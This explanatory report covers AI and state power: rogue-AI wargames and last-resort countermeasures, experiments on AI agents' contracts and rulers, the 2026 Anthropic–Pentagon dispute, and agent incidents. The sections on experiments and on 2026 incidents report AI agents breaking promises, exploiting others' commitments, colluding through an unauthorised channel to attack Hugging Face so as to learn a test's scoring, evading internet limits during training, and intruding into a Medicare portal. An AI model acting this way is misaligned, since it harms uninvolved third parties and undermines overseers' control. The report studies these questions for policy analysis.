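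Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players often suggested relaxing energy regulations to help American companies, and some options would have given the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

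The same official could reasonably recommend confronting China in Two Moonshots and cooperating with it in Robot Insurgency. But a real government might face both crises, and its response to a race could weaken its response to a rogue AI. If it had bypassed its own checks and treated China as an enemy for a year, it would be less likely to notice a dangerous system or get Chinese help.

Cooperation is also easier to recommend when nobody in the exercise is playing China. Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior leaders, has separate teams for the United States, China, Russia and NATO. According to the Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, an AI incident in the 2018 session brought the American team close to starting a nuclear war. The other teams didn't hear about it until the final debriefing. A single session doesn't establish a pattern, but it suggests that officials who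 call cooperation vital might not tell other governments about an AI incident when one happens.

### Measures of last resort

The players in Robot Insurgency who suggested electromagnetic pulses had no way to find out whether they would work. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who helped write the report on that exercise, takes up the question in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes an AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens both the government's survival and people's lives on a large scale. He then examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

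A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics below. Nobody knows how much damage it would do in practice, because buildings and surge protection shield equipment, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would strongly affect only a limited area. In Vermeer's rough example, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

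Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has no central switch. Many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States, and traffic can usually take another route if one is blocked. A capable AI might find its own routes through machines it already controlled. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, public safety and military operations would suffer.

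The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other options, partly because a government could give its AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But these tools are still speculative. Restrictions that kept the government's AI under control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue one, and without them it might go rogue too.

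Vermeer points out that an electromagnetic pulse would be worth using only if it did more damage to the AI than to people's ability to keep fighting. The same condition applies to an internet shutdown. It becomes harder to meet as states automate, because a government that ran its ministries and army on AI might disable them before it stopped the AI it was fighting.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures in layers. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would work about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3). But the failures would probably not be independent, since an AI capable enough to survive one measure would be more likely to survive the others.

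Vermeer's pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Before an AI spreads, a state could still use its control of land and electricity. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Because the second kind is possible, he argues for investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is essential.

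### What the exercises can't settle

Many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. This is weak evidence about a real conflict, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread through the world's digital systems. It was also set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players were asked to assume that vulnerabilities would be much the same as today's, so only the attackers had improved. Real defenders would probably have better AI too, and some players in every run wanted plans for developing it during an attack.

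The scenario's writers had to guess at a realistic strength for the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for most components of loss of control. It adds that weak findings in current systems don't disprove the theoretical arguments, because the danger may appear only in more capable ones. Future writers will be able to draw on the real incidents of 2026, but they will still have to guess how strong the next systems will be.

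The players were few, and they were far from a random sample. Robot Insurgency had 50 players across its four runs, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Even if only half of all possible groups would react in a certain way, four randomly chosen groups would all react that way one time in 16. RAND also looked for people with experience of AI policy or an interest in it, so the players may have taken the threat more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

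Most of the participants in these exercises came from North America and Western Europe. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, widens the range of countries only slightly, since it draws on a day of discussion held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. American players can say they would want China's help, but their discussions are poor evidence of whether Chinese officials would give it.

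These limits matter less when an exercise reveals gaps in procedure. If experienced officials don't know how to shut down a fleet of drones, that is a problem however strong a real AI turns out to be, and it would also be a problem if the attackers were terrorists.

The exercises provide even less evidence about whether states and AI systems could reach agreements. The rogue AI in Robot Insurgency never communicated with the players, who wanted to understand its motives and find a way to talk to it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, but RAND's summary doesn't mention negotiation with an AI.

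In some recent wargames, AI systems have played the roles of states. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés, and experts judged whether its behaviour was plausibly Russian. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. An AI that imitates a government well may behave differently when it pursues its own aims.

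Robot Insurgency could easily include a bargain. In the second turn, the agents could offer to restore the power supply in exchange for two data centres. Players would have to decide whether to negotiate with something they couldn't identify, which copies a deal would cover, and whether to tell China. This could show a lot about how officials would bargain, but not whether the AI would keep its side of the deal, because people would have to write that choice into the scenario.

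## What experiments with AI agents show about agreements and authority

When an AI model plays one of the parties, researchers don't have to script its choices. They can offer it a deal, give it a reason to break the deal, and record what it does. They can also put several models into an invented society and see whether the models accept a ruler. These experiments are small and artificial, but they let researchers observe how AI agents behave, which history and crisis exercises can't do.

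### Promises and contracts on a game board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-player game called CT-Bench. Both players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. The start and goal are green, every other square is red or blue, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player has 14 red chips, the other has 14 blue, and each also has two green. Players who reach the goal score 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and those who don't reach it score nothing.

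The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who takes it keeps ten chips and scores 70. Of the 80 boards, 20 let both players finish alone, 20 let neither, and 40 let only the red player.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they don't have to keep those promises. Breaking a promise to pay one chip saves 5 points and can make the other player lose all 70. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. On average, they failed to honour 32% of their promises, either by choice or because they had no suitable chip left. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Being copies of the same model didn't make the players loyal to each other when each was pursuing its own score.

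Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In some games, another AI model turned the agreed terms into code that listed which player would supply the chips for which square. The program took the chips automatically, and a player who didn't have them lost its entire score. In other games, the code transferred points between players who reached the goal. The researchers also tried contracts in ordinary language. For these, the other model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

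The table shows the players' combined score as a share of the 140-point maximum, averaged over the six models. The last column comes from a version of the game in which players could swap chips immediately.

| Contract | Players could otherwise only make promises | Players could otherwise swap chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 81% |
| Code that pays for squares | 89% | 84% |
| Code that transfers points | 78% | 82% |
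| Ordinary language | 75% | 73% |

Average scores were about 17 points higher, out of 140, when code paid for squares than when agents relied on promises. They were only about 4 points higher with code than with swaps, and the margins of error for those two averages overlap. Enforcement helped most when one side had to wait for the other to perform, as the theory of commitment problems would suggest.

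Contracts in ordinary language did slightly worse than no contract at all, because players relied on them too much. On boards where neither player could finish alone, they needed four chips from each other in total, but a typical contract covered only 2.6 squares. They therefore had to make further deals, and they made about half as many with a contract in ordinary language as with one in code. On these boards, both players finished in 46% of games with a contract in ordinary language, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract in code. The model that interpreted the ordinary-language contracts doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since it made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved.

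This is discouraging for treaties between states and AI systems. A promise to respect a government's authority is much harder to turn into code than a promise to pay for a red square, so the most important terms would probably stay in ordinary language.

The experiment also tested bargaining between unequal players. Where only the red player could finish alone, code that paid for squares raised the blue player's average score by 68% and left the red player's about the same. Mohseni's argument about bargaining would lead us to expect the stronger side to keep most of the gain. Wyse and colleagues think the models may not have worked out how to use their advantage. Other results support this. Contracts about points are simpler to calculate, and on these boards 39% of them promised points to only one player. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position and chips, the stronger side gained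 a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't. More capable models might therefore drive much harder bargains.

### When the stakes sound serious

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, which GPT-5.1 had written from a catalogue of AI risks. Each story is structured as a simple game in which two players each choose between two actions without consulting each other. In one story, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival makes the same decision.

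The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. In stories built as a prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 47% of cases. This rate varied widely by model, with two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperating in 98% of these stories and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

Even the cooperative models did not cooperate in every setting. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating almost always to almost never. This may be sensible, since defecting in a game with only numerical payoffs harms no one. But a government that had tested a model only on stories about arms control would not know how the model would act if it treated a real dispute as a calculation.

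Cooperative models also did worse when paired with different models. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome in 88% of all stories with a copy of itself, but in 67% on average with the other models. Tests that pair a model with its own copy, as CT-Bench does, may therefore make agreements look easier than they would be between rival companies' systems.

Cobben and colleagues then added a sentence to each story to test whether it would improve the choices of six of the models. When they told a model that the other party had signed a binding contract to cooperate, the share of best outcomes rose by only 3 percentage points, from 62%. The contract made outcomes much worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and crash if neither does. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side was bound to swerve. Both sides were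 told this, so crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

This happened largely because the contract bound only the other party. The experiment therefore tested whether a model would take advantage of someone else's commitment, not whether it would keep its own. A state might hope to reassure an AI system by binding itself first, for instance by giving up the ability to switch the system off, but some of these models would have taken advantage of that commitment.

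By far the most effective addition was a message saying that a respected mediator had privately recommended the cooperative action. It raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, to about 93%, although the mediator had no power to punish anyone. The models seem to accept authority readily, but they may have been following a hint in the text rather than obeying an institution, because developers train models to follow instructions and the message named the action to take.

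### Nine agents and a ruler

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, asked whether AI agents would create an authority where none existed. (Gordon Dai, the lead author, is not the Dai who wrote about economies of scale.) They simulated a society of nine agents, all using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each agent began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. An agent that was robbed could fight back or concede, and if it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate in exchange for protection.

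In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, which took 21 days in one run. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a common ruler to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%. Dai and colleagues compare this with Hobbes's account of the covenant that ends a war of all against all.

However, the simulation's rules strongly favored the outcome Hobbes described, a single ruler. Submission was permanent, and when a superior submitted to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise. Eight submissions by independent agents were enough to reduce the original nine to one ruler. Human rulers can face rebellion and secession, but neither was possible in the simulation.

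The instructions also affected the violence and the peace. They told any agent with less than one unit of food to rob someone, and told it when conceding would be worthwhile. After submitting, an agent could not resist its superior or start an action against it, so some kinds of conflict became impossible.

The agents still had to choose to concede, and they didn't always. When the researchers restricted GPT-3.5 to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and fought back. Agents that could remember only the latest events were slower to submit, apparently because they forgot how often they had lost. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern arose from drives and constraints they had supplied, and call the study a thought experiment. It shows that AI agents can establish a sovereign in the way Hobbes described when they have few alternatives, but it is weak evidence that they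 would do so on their own.

### Elected leaders and appointed kings

Two experiments from 2026 test authority in more demanding ways, though neither repeats the design of *Artificial Leviathan*. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared resource that regrew after each harvest but ran out for good if they took too much. Candidates wrote policies for managing it, and the other agents voted. Every agent then decided privately how much to take, and could ignore the winning policy.

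Elected leadership increased the groups' welfare by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. The voters most often chose candidates instructed to value the group's reward. But the researchers set up the elections, and part of the benefit may have come from having a common plan, whoever wrote it.

Authority had the opposite effect in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version, all four are equals. In another, one agent is a king who sees what the others have taken and can then take any amount of what is left. GPT-5 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run with equals and in no run with a king. Each condition had only five runs per model, but five of the six models for which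 Borah gives detailed results did worse under a king. The sixth, GPT-4o, did worse once the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

In GPT-4o-mini's games, the king took 96% of what the subjects left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. A king who understood the game would not have done this. Each agent scores a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 scores 20 (15/3 + 60/4), and the pool refills, so he can repeat this for 12 rounds and score 240. A king who takes everything scores 25 once and then nothing. Tilly's princes had a similar reason not to ruin their subjects.

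In two runs that lasted all 12 rounds, one with GPT-4o and one with OpenAI's o3, the king did take little at first, but it took a large share in the final round. A ruler that behaves well only because it expects future income has no reason to do so once that income is about to end. Salib and Goldstein's case for trade with AI has the same problem.

The two experiments are compatible because their leaders had different powers. Faulkner's leaders could propose rules and be voted out at the next election, while Borah's king could take the whole pool and nobody could remove him. This difference matters more for the future of states than whether agents will accept some authority. But both experiments set these powers in advance. According to *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), existing simulations focus mainly on short-term coordination and exchanges between two parties,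 so there is little evidence on how AI agents would build an authority over a long period.

### Who enforces the rules

The CT-Bench contracts worked because the players couldn't escape them. The program moved the chips whether or not the giver still wanted to give them up, and no player could alter the program, bribe the model that interpreted the contract or leave with the other player's chips. The experiment therefore shows how AI agents use agreements that are sure to be enforced. In a dispute between a state and a powerful AI system, it's uncertain whether anyone could enforce the agreement, and the experiment can't resolve that.

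Researchers could partly relax this condition by letting players pay to disable the program. If this cost three chips, or 15 points, a player who still owed two chips would lose 5 points by disabling it, and one who owed five would gain 10. The experiment could then measure whether models disable the program when they would gain points, or refuse even then. But the researchers would still have set the price, and in a real conflict nobody would know beforehand how much such an attack would lose them.

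Low stakes also limit what these experiments show. Cobben's stories mention wars and failing power grids, but the model's answer has no effect on either. An AI judge that read the reasoning of ten models found signs that they recognised the test and changed their behaviour in only 0.34% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its answer. In CT-Bench, players can gain or lose only points. None of them risks deletion or gains computing power, so a model that keeps a promise worth 5 points might still break one if a data centre were at stake.

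The models have also been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of kings, contracts and elections, and very probably summaries of Hobbes. When they accept a ruler, they may be repeating a pattern from that writing. The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how intelligent agents in general would organise themselves. This is less of a problem for predicting how similarly trained systems will behave, because they will have learned from the same kind of writing. But developers increasingly train models by rewarding success at tasks, which could weaken the patterns learned from human text.

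The failures in these experiments, such as the broken promises between copies of one model, should be a better guide to other settings than the successes. The failures occurred even under easy conditions, while the successes depended on referees, elections or rules of submission that the researchers provided. Every agent could also choose only from a list of moves. Agents with access to real computers have more options, and some have already coordinated in ways that nobody planned.

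## What governments, AI companies and AI agents have done to one another

In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic fought over two clauses in a contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person deciding. The dispute came to involve the president, at least a dozen federal agencies and two courts, and it is the best recent evidence of what a state can make an AI company do.

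### The contract and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military had looser terms than other customers, and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans, because it could neither see nor block what the military asked the models to do.

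In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It kept the surveillance ban because it thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It kept the weapons ban because it considered current models too unreliable, though it accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence.

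On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the bans. If it didn't, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger while also treating its product as essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February.

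The following afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that already relied on it six months to do so. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* observed that this would have devastated the company, which depends on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all military contractors. OpenAI said the same evening that it had agreed to supply models for the military's classified work.

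The department's formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. Amodei said in a statement the next day that the letter plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

### Who obeyed, and what the courts decided

Civilian agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Anthropic didn't resist the removal. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and he took his objections to court.

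Some officials went on dealing with Anthropic as if it were an ordinary supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei on the morning of 4 March that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had just called the company a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, gives Michael's explanation that Mythos was a separate matter because it could find and fix software flaws.

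The department had acted under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert military systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She found that the government had punished it for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and hadn't given it a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models the military had already installed, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

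The other law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's "noble intentions" make no difference under this law. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive interference, not a company openly enforcing known limits on its product.

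The evidence that Claude might fail in a military operation was thin. The model had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive's remarks to a military contractor led defence officials to suspect that the company disapproved of a military operation, which media reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The D.C. Circuit says the episode left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before any of the orders, that he had no objection to the operation. A commander could still reasonably want more, since that assurance covered only one operation.

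| Order | What people did about it | What courts had decided by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products (Trump, 27 February) | Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days; NASA reportedly took up Mythos in April | Unlawful retaliation, according to the California court |
| Military contractors must do no business at all with Anthropic (Hegseth, 27 February) | The department's letter of 4 March asked for much less | Beyond Hegseth's powers, according to the California court |
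| The military must exclude Anthropic under the law about an "adversary" (3 March) | The department began removing Claude over 180 days | Permanently blocked |
| The military must exclude Anthropic under the law about "any person" (3 March) | The department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products | Upheld, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to keep Anthropic out of military work. The law firm also asks whether the Washington ruling would extend to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or to a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government department for not paying its bills.

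Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

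Being designated a supply chain risk didn't ruin Anthropic. It sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and complained that it wouldn't allow weapons development. RedState, which supports the administration, reports that Anthropic does allow it. The shares had opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $87.63 the morning after the sale, but they had begun to fall before Michael spoke, so the drop doesn't reliably show how much a hostile official can reduce a company's value.

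### Can an army accept a supplier's refusal?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, makes the bluntest argument for the government. He argues that laws depend on someone with the power to enforce them, which among states means armed force. A few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do, and Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson argues, a company that decides how its models may be used is building a power base that could rival the American military, which the United States can't tolerate. In his view, the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. Thompson says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he concedes that current models aren't powerful enough to rival the military.

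A gentler version of the argument appeals to democracy. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He adds that terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are open to interpretation, so whoever interprets the contract would influence military policy. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, says the military can't trust a system that a private company could switch off at any moment. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

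The simplest reply is that a company may lawfully refuse a contract. *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, which technology founders and investors circulated, says that two parties who can't agree on terms normally part ways. The journalist Timothy B. Lee asked Lewin why the government hadn't simply declined to renew the contract. The courts disagreed, but not on this point. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its right to exclude Anthropic but did not require Anthropic to sell on the government's terms. The dispute is over how much harm a government may do to a company for refusing.

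Refusing to sell a weapon also doesn't give a company command of an army. Anthropic never claimed the right to use force, and it had no switch of the kind Lewin feared, because it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model that the military had installed. Amodei wrote in March that operational decisions belong to the military. The closest thing to a claim over operations is in Michael's account to the court of a meeting in December 2025. He said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans. If this is accurate, officials had good reason to dislike the arrangement, since they might have had to negotiate with a supplier during a missile attack. But they could avoid this by using another company's model.

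A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto only if the government has no other willing supplier. If each supplier had an independent 20% chance of refusing some use, the chance that three would all refuse is less than 1% (0.2^3). Real suppliers are less independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and if the best engineers everywhere refused the same work, having several suppliers would help much less. But in February 2026, the department replaced Anthropic in classified work within hours, at least on paper. Thompson's argument would be much stronger if one company's model were far ahead of every other.

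Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, think people shouldn't rely on either side's good intentions. They argue that Congress should forbid any military use of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and should strengthen the legal protections around procurement if the public dislikes how the government treats suppliers. Thompson also wants new laws on surveillance. Their position gives the decision to elected representatives, but until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" includes anything that legislators failed to foresee.

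The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more for the future of the state than Anthropic's loss of a customer. Governments have long worried that soldiers and clerks would refuse orders. The majority treated a model's trained tendency to refuse as a defect for which the government may exclude it, and left the president and the secretary to weigh the risk of refusal against the risk of an AI choosing the wrong targets. Other suppliers now have a reason to build models that do whatever a lawful customer asks. Such models would strengthen the government's command of its machines and remove one obstacle to replacement from within.

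The dispute supports the view that states keep control over AI companies. The government removed a supplier it distrusted, the supplier went to court instead of resorting to sabotage, and a judge then blocked part of the government's action. As with the East India Company, the state could reach the supplier's people and money. But Claude was the subject of the dispute rather than a party to it, so the case doesn't show what would happen if an AI system objected to its own removal.

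### An export order, European fines and a voluntary accord

Export controls gave the American government a quicker way to act against Anthropic. The company suspended Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, after an export-control order. If Miotti is right that the government forced the suspension, this is stronger evidence that the government can command AI companies than the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic never gave way. The government used a trade law and did not have to send soldiers or police into a data centre.

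Anthropic stayed in the market after the suspension and released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The suspension is weak evidence of what the government could do about an unwilling developer or an open-weight model, because Anthropic wanted to stay in business in the United States and ran Fable 5 on computers it could control.

The European Union influences AI companies mainly by controlling access to its market. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer outside Europe could avoid the rules by leaving the European market, so the Commission has the most power over companies that need European customers.

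These powers show what European governments intend to do, but not yet whether a company would comply with an order it thought would ruin it. The EU has also been willing to delay the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI. Changes that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee the work. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

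Of these events, the accord comes closest to the agreements that some writers hope could bind states and AI, but its only parties are people and their companies. It also has nothing to make a promise credible once that promise becomes hard to keep. A company that broke the accord would lose some goodwill in Washington. That goodwill may matter a lot while the president can cut off the company's federal customers with a social-media post, but Anthropic had already shown that it would give it up over two contract clauses.

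### Agents that went outside their instructions

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and they were not supposed to communicate with one another. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

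METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. This narrow motive came from the task people had given them, yet hundreds of agents pursued it by attacking a real company that had nothing to do with setting the test. This fits the worry about instrumental convergence.

The attack also shows that unplanned cooperation between agents is possible in practice. About 58% of the agents that were in contact took part. But acting together briefly doesn't make them a government, and no report shows an agent seeking to govern anybody, in this incident or any other from 2026. The finding about the agents' motive is uncertain because it depends on interpreting what they did and wrote, but a claim that they wanted political power would need its own evidence.

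In RAND's invented attack, officials struggled because nobody knew who was responsible. Hugging Face had a small version of this problem when it was attacked from 11 to 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the advantage of owning the agents, but it learned about the attack only after that disclosure and didn't work out that its agents were probably to blame until 20 July.

A government waited far longer to hear that an AI agent had intruded into an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent entered the portal on 18 June 2026, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A state can therefore be unaware for almost three months that an AI agent has been inside one of its systems. The dates alone don't establish who was slow, because a developer may not discover what its agent has done until it reviews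 its records.

This delay weakens the argument that gradual progress gives governments time to respond, because a government can't act on a warning it hasn't received. If the Medicare agent had been copying itself or preparing further attacks, it would have had 84 days before officials began to look for it. There is no sign that it was doing anything like this, so the incident is better evidence of poor reporting than of dangerous intentions.

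In both cases people could still stop the systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and in August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September another agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused most other work with its most capable models, including their use of tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

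These pauses support the view that people still control AI systems, but those people worked for the developer. OpenAI decided when to stop and what would justify starting again. The pauses also applied to models on the company's own computers, before or outside public release. It would be harder to pause a system that hospitals and tax offices used every hour, and a pause by the developer would not stop copies running elsewhere.

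### Ministers, risk scores and what depends on them

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a software assistant on the government's website for public services, would take charge of public procurement. He promised that its tenders would be free of corruption. The idea has an obvious appeal in a country where people suspect officials of selling contracts, because software has no relatives to favor.

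But the title didn't give Diella a minister's authority. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. He can change the software or switch it off, and voters and parliament can hold him responsible for what it does. Diella's appointment is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing ministers. Even if the software scored every bid, the people who chose the scoring rules and could overrule the result would hold much of the power. A tender in which Diella's choice stood over a minister's objection would be much better evidence.

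Systems with plainer names have had more influence over real decisions. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule the estimate, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted it about 95% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show whether the algorithm effectively determines the outcome, because officers could have examined each case and agreed, or accepted the estimate for lack of time.

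In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which gave an unusual chance to see how much the American government had come to depend on one AI supplier. Many agencies dropped Claude within days and kept working, which suggests that they used it as a convenience. Other agencies had more work to do before they could stop. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

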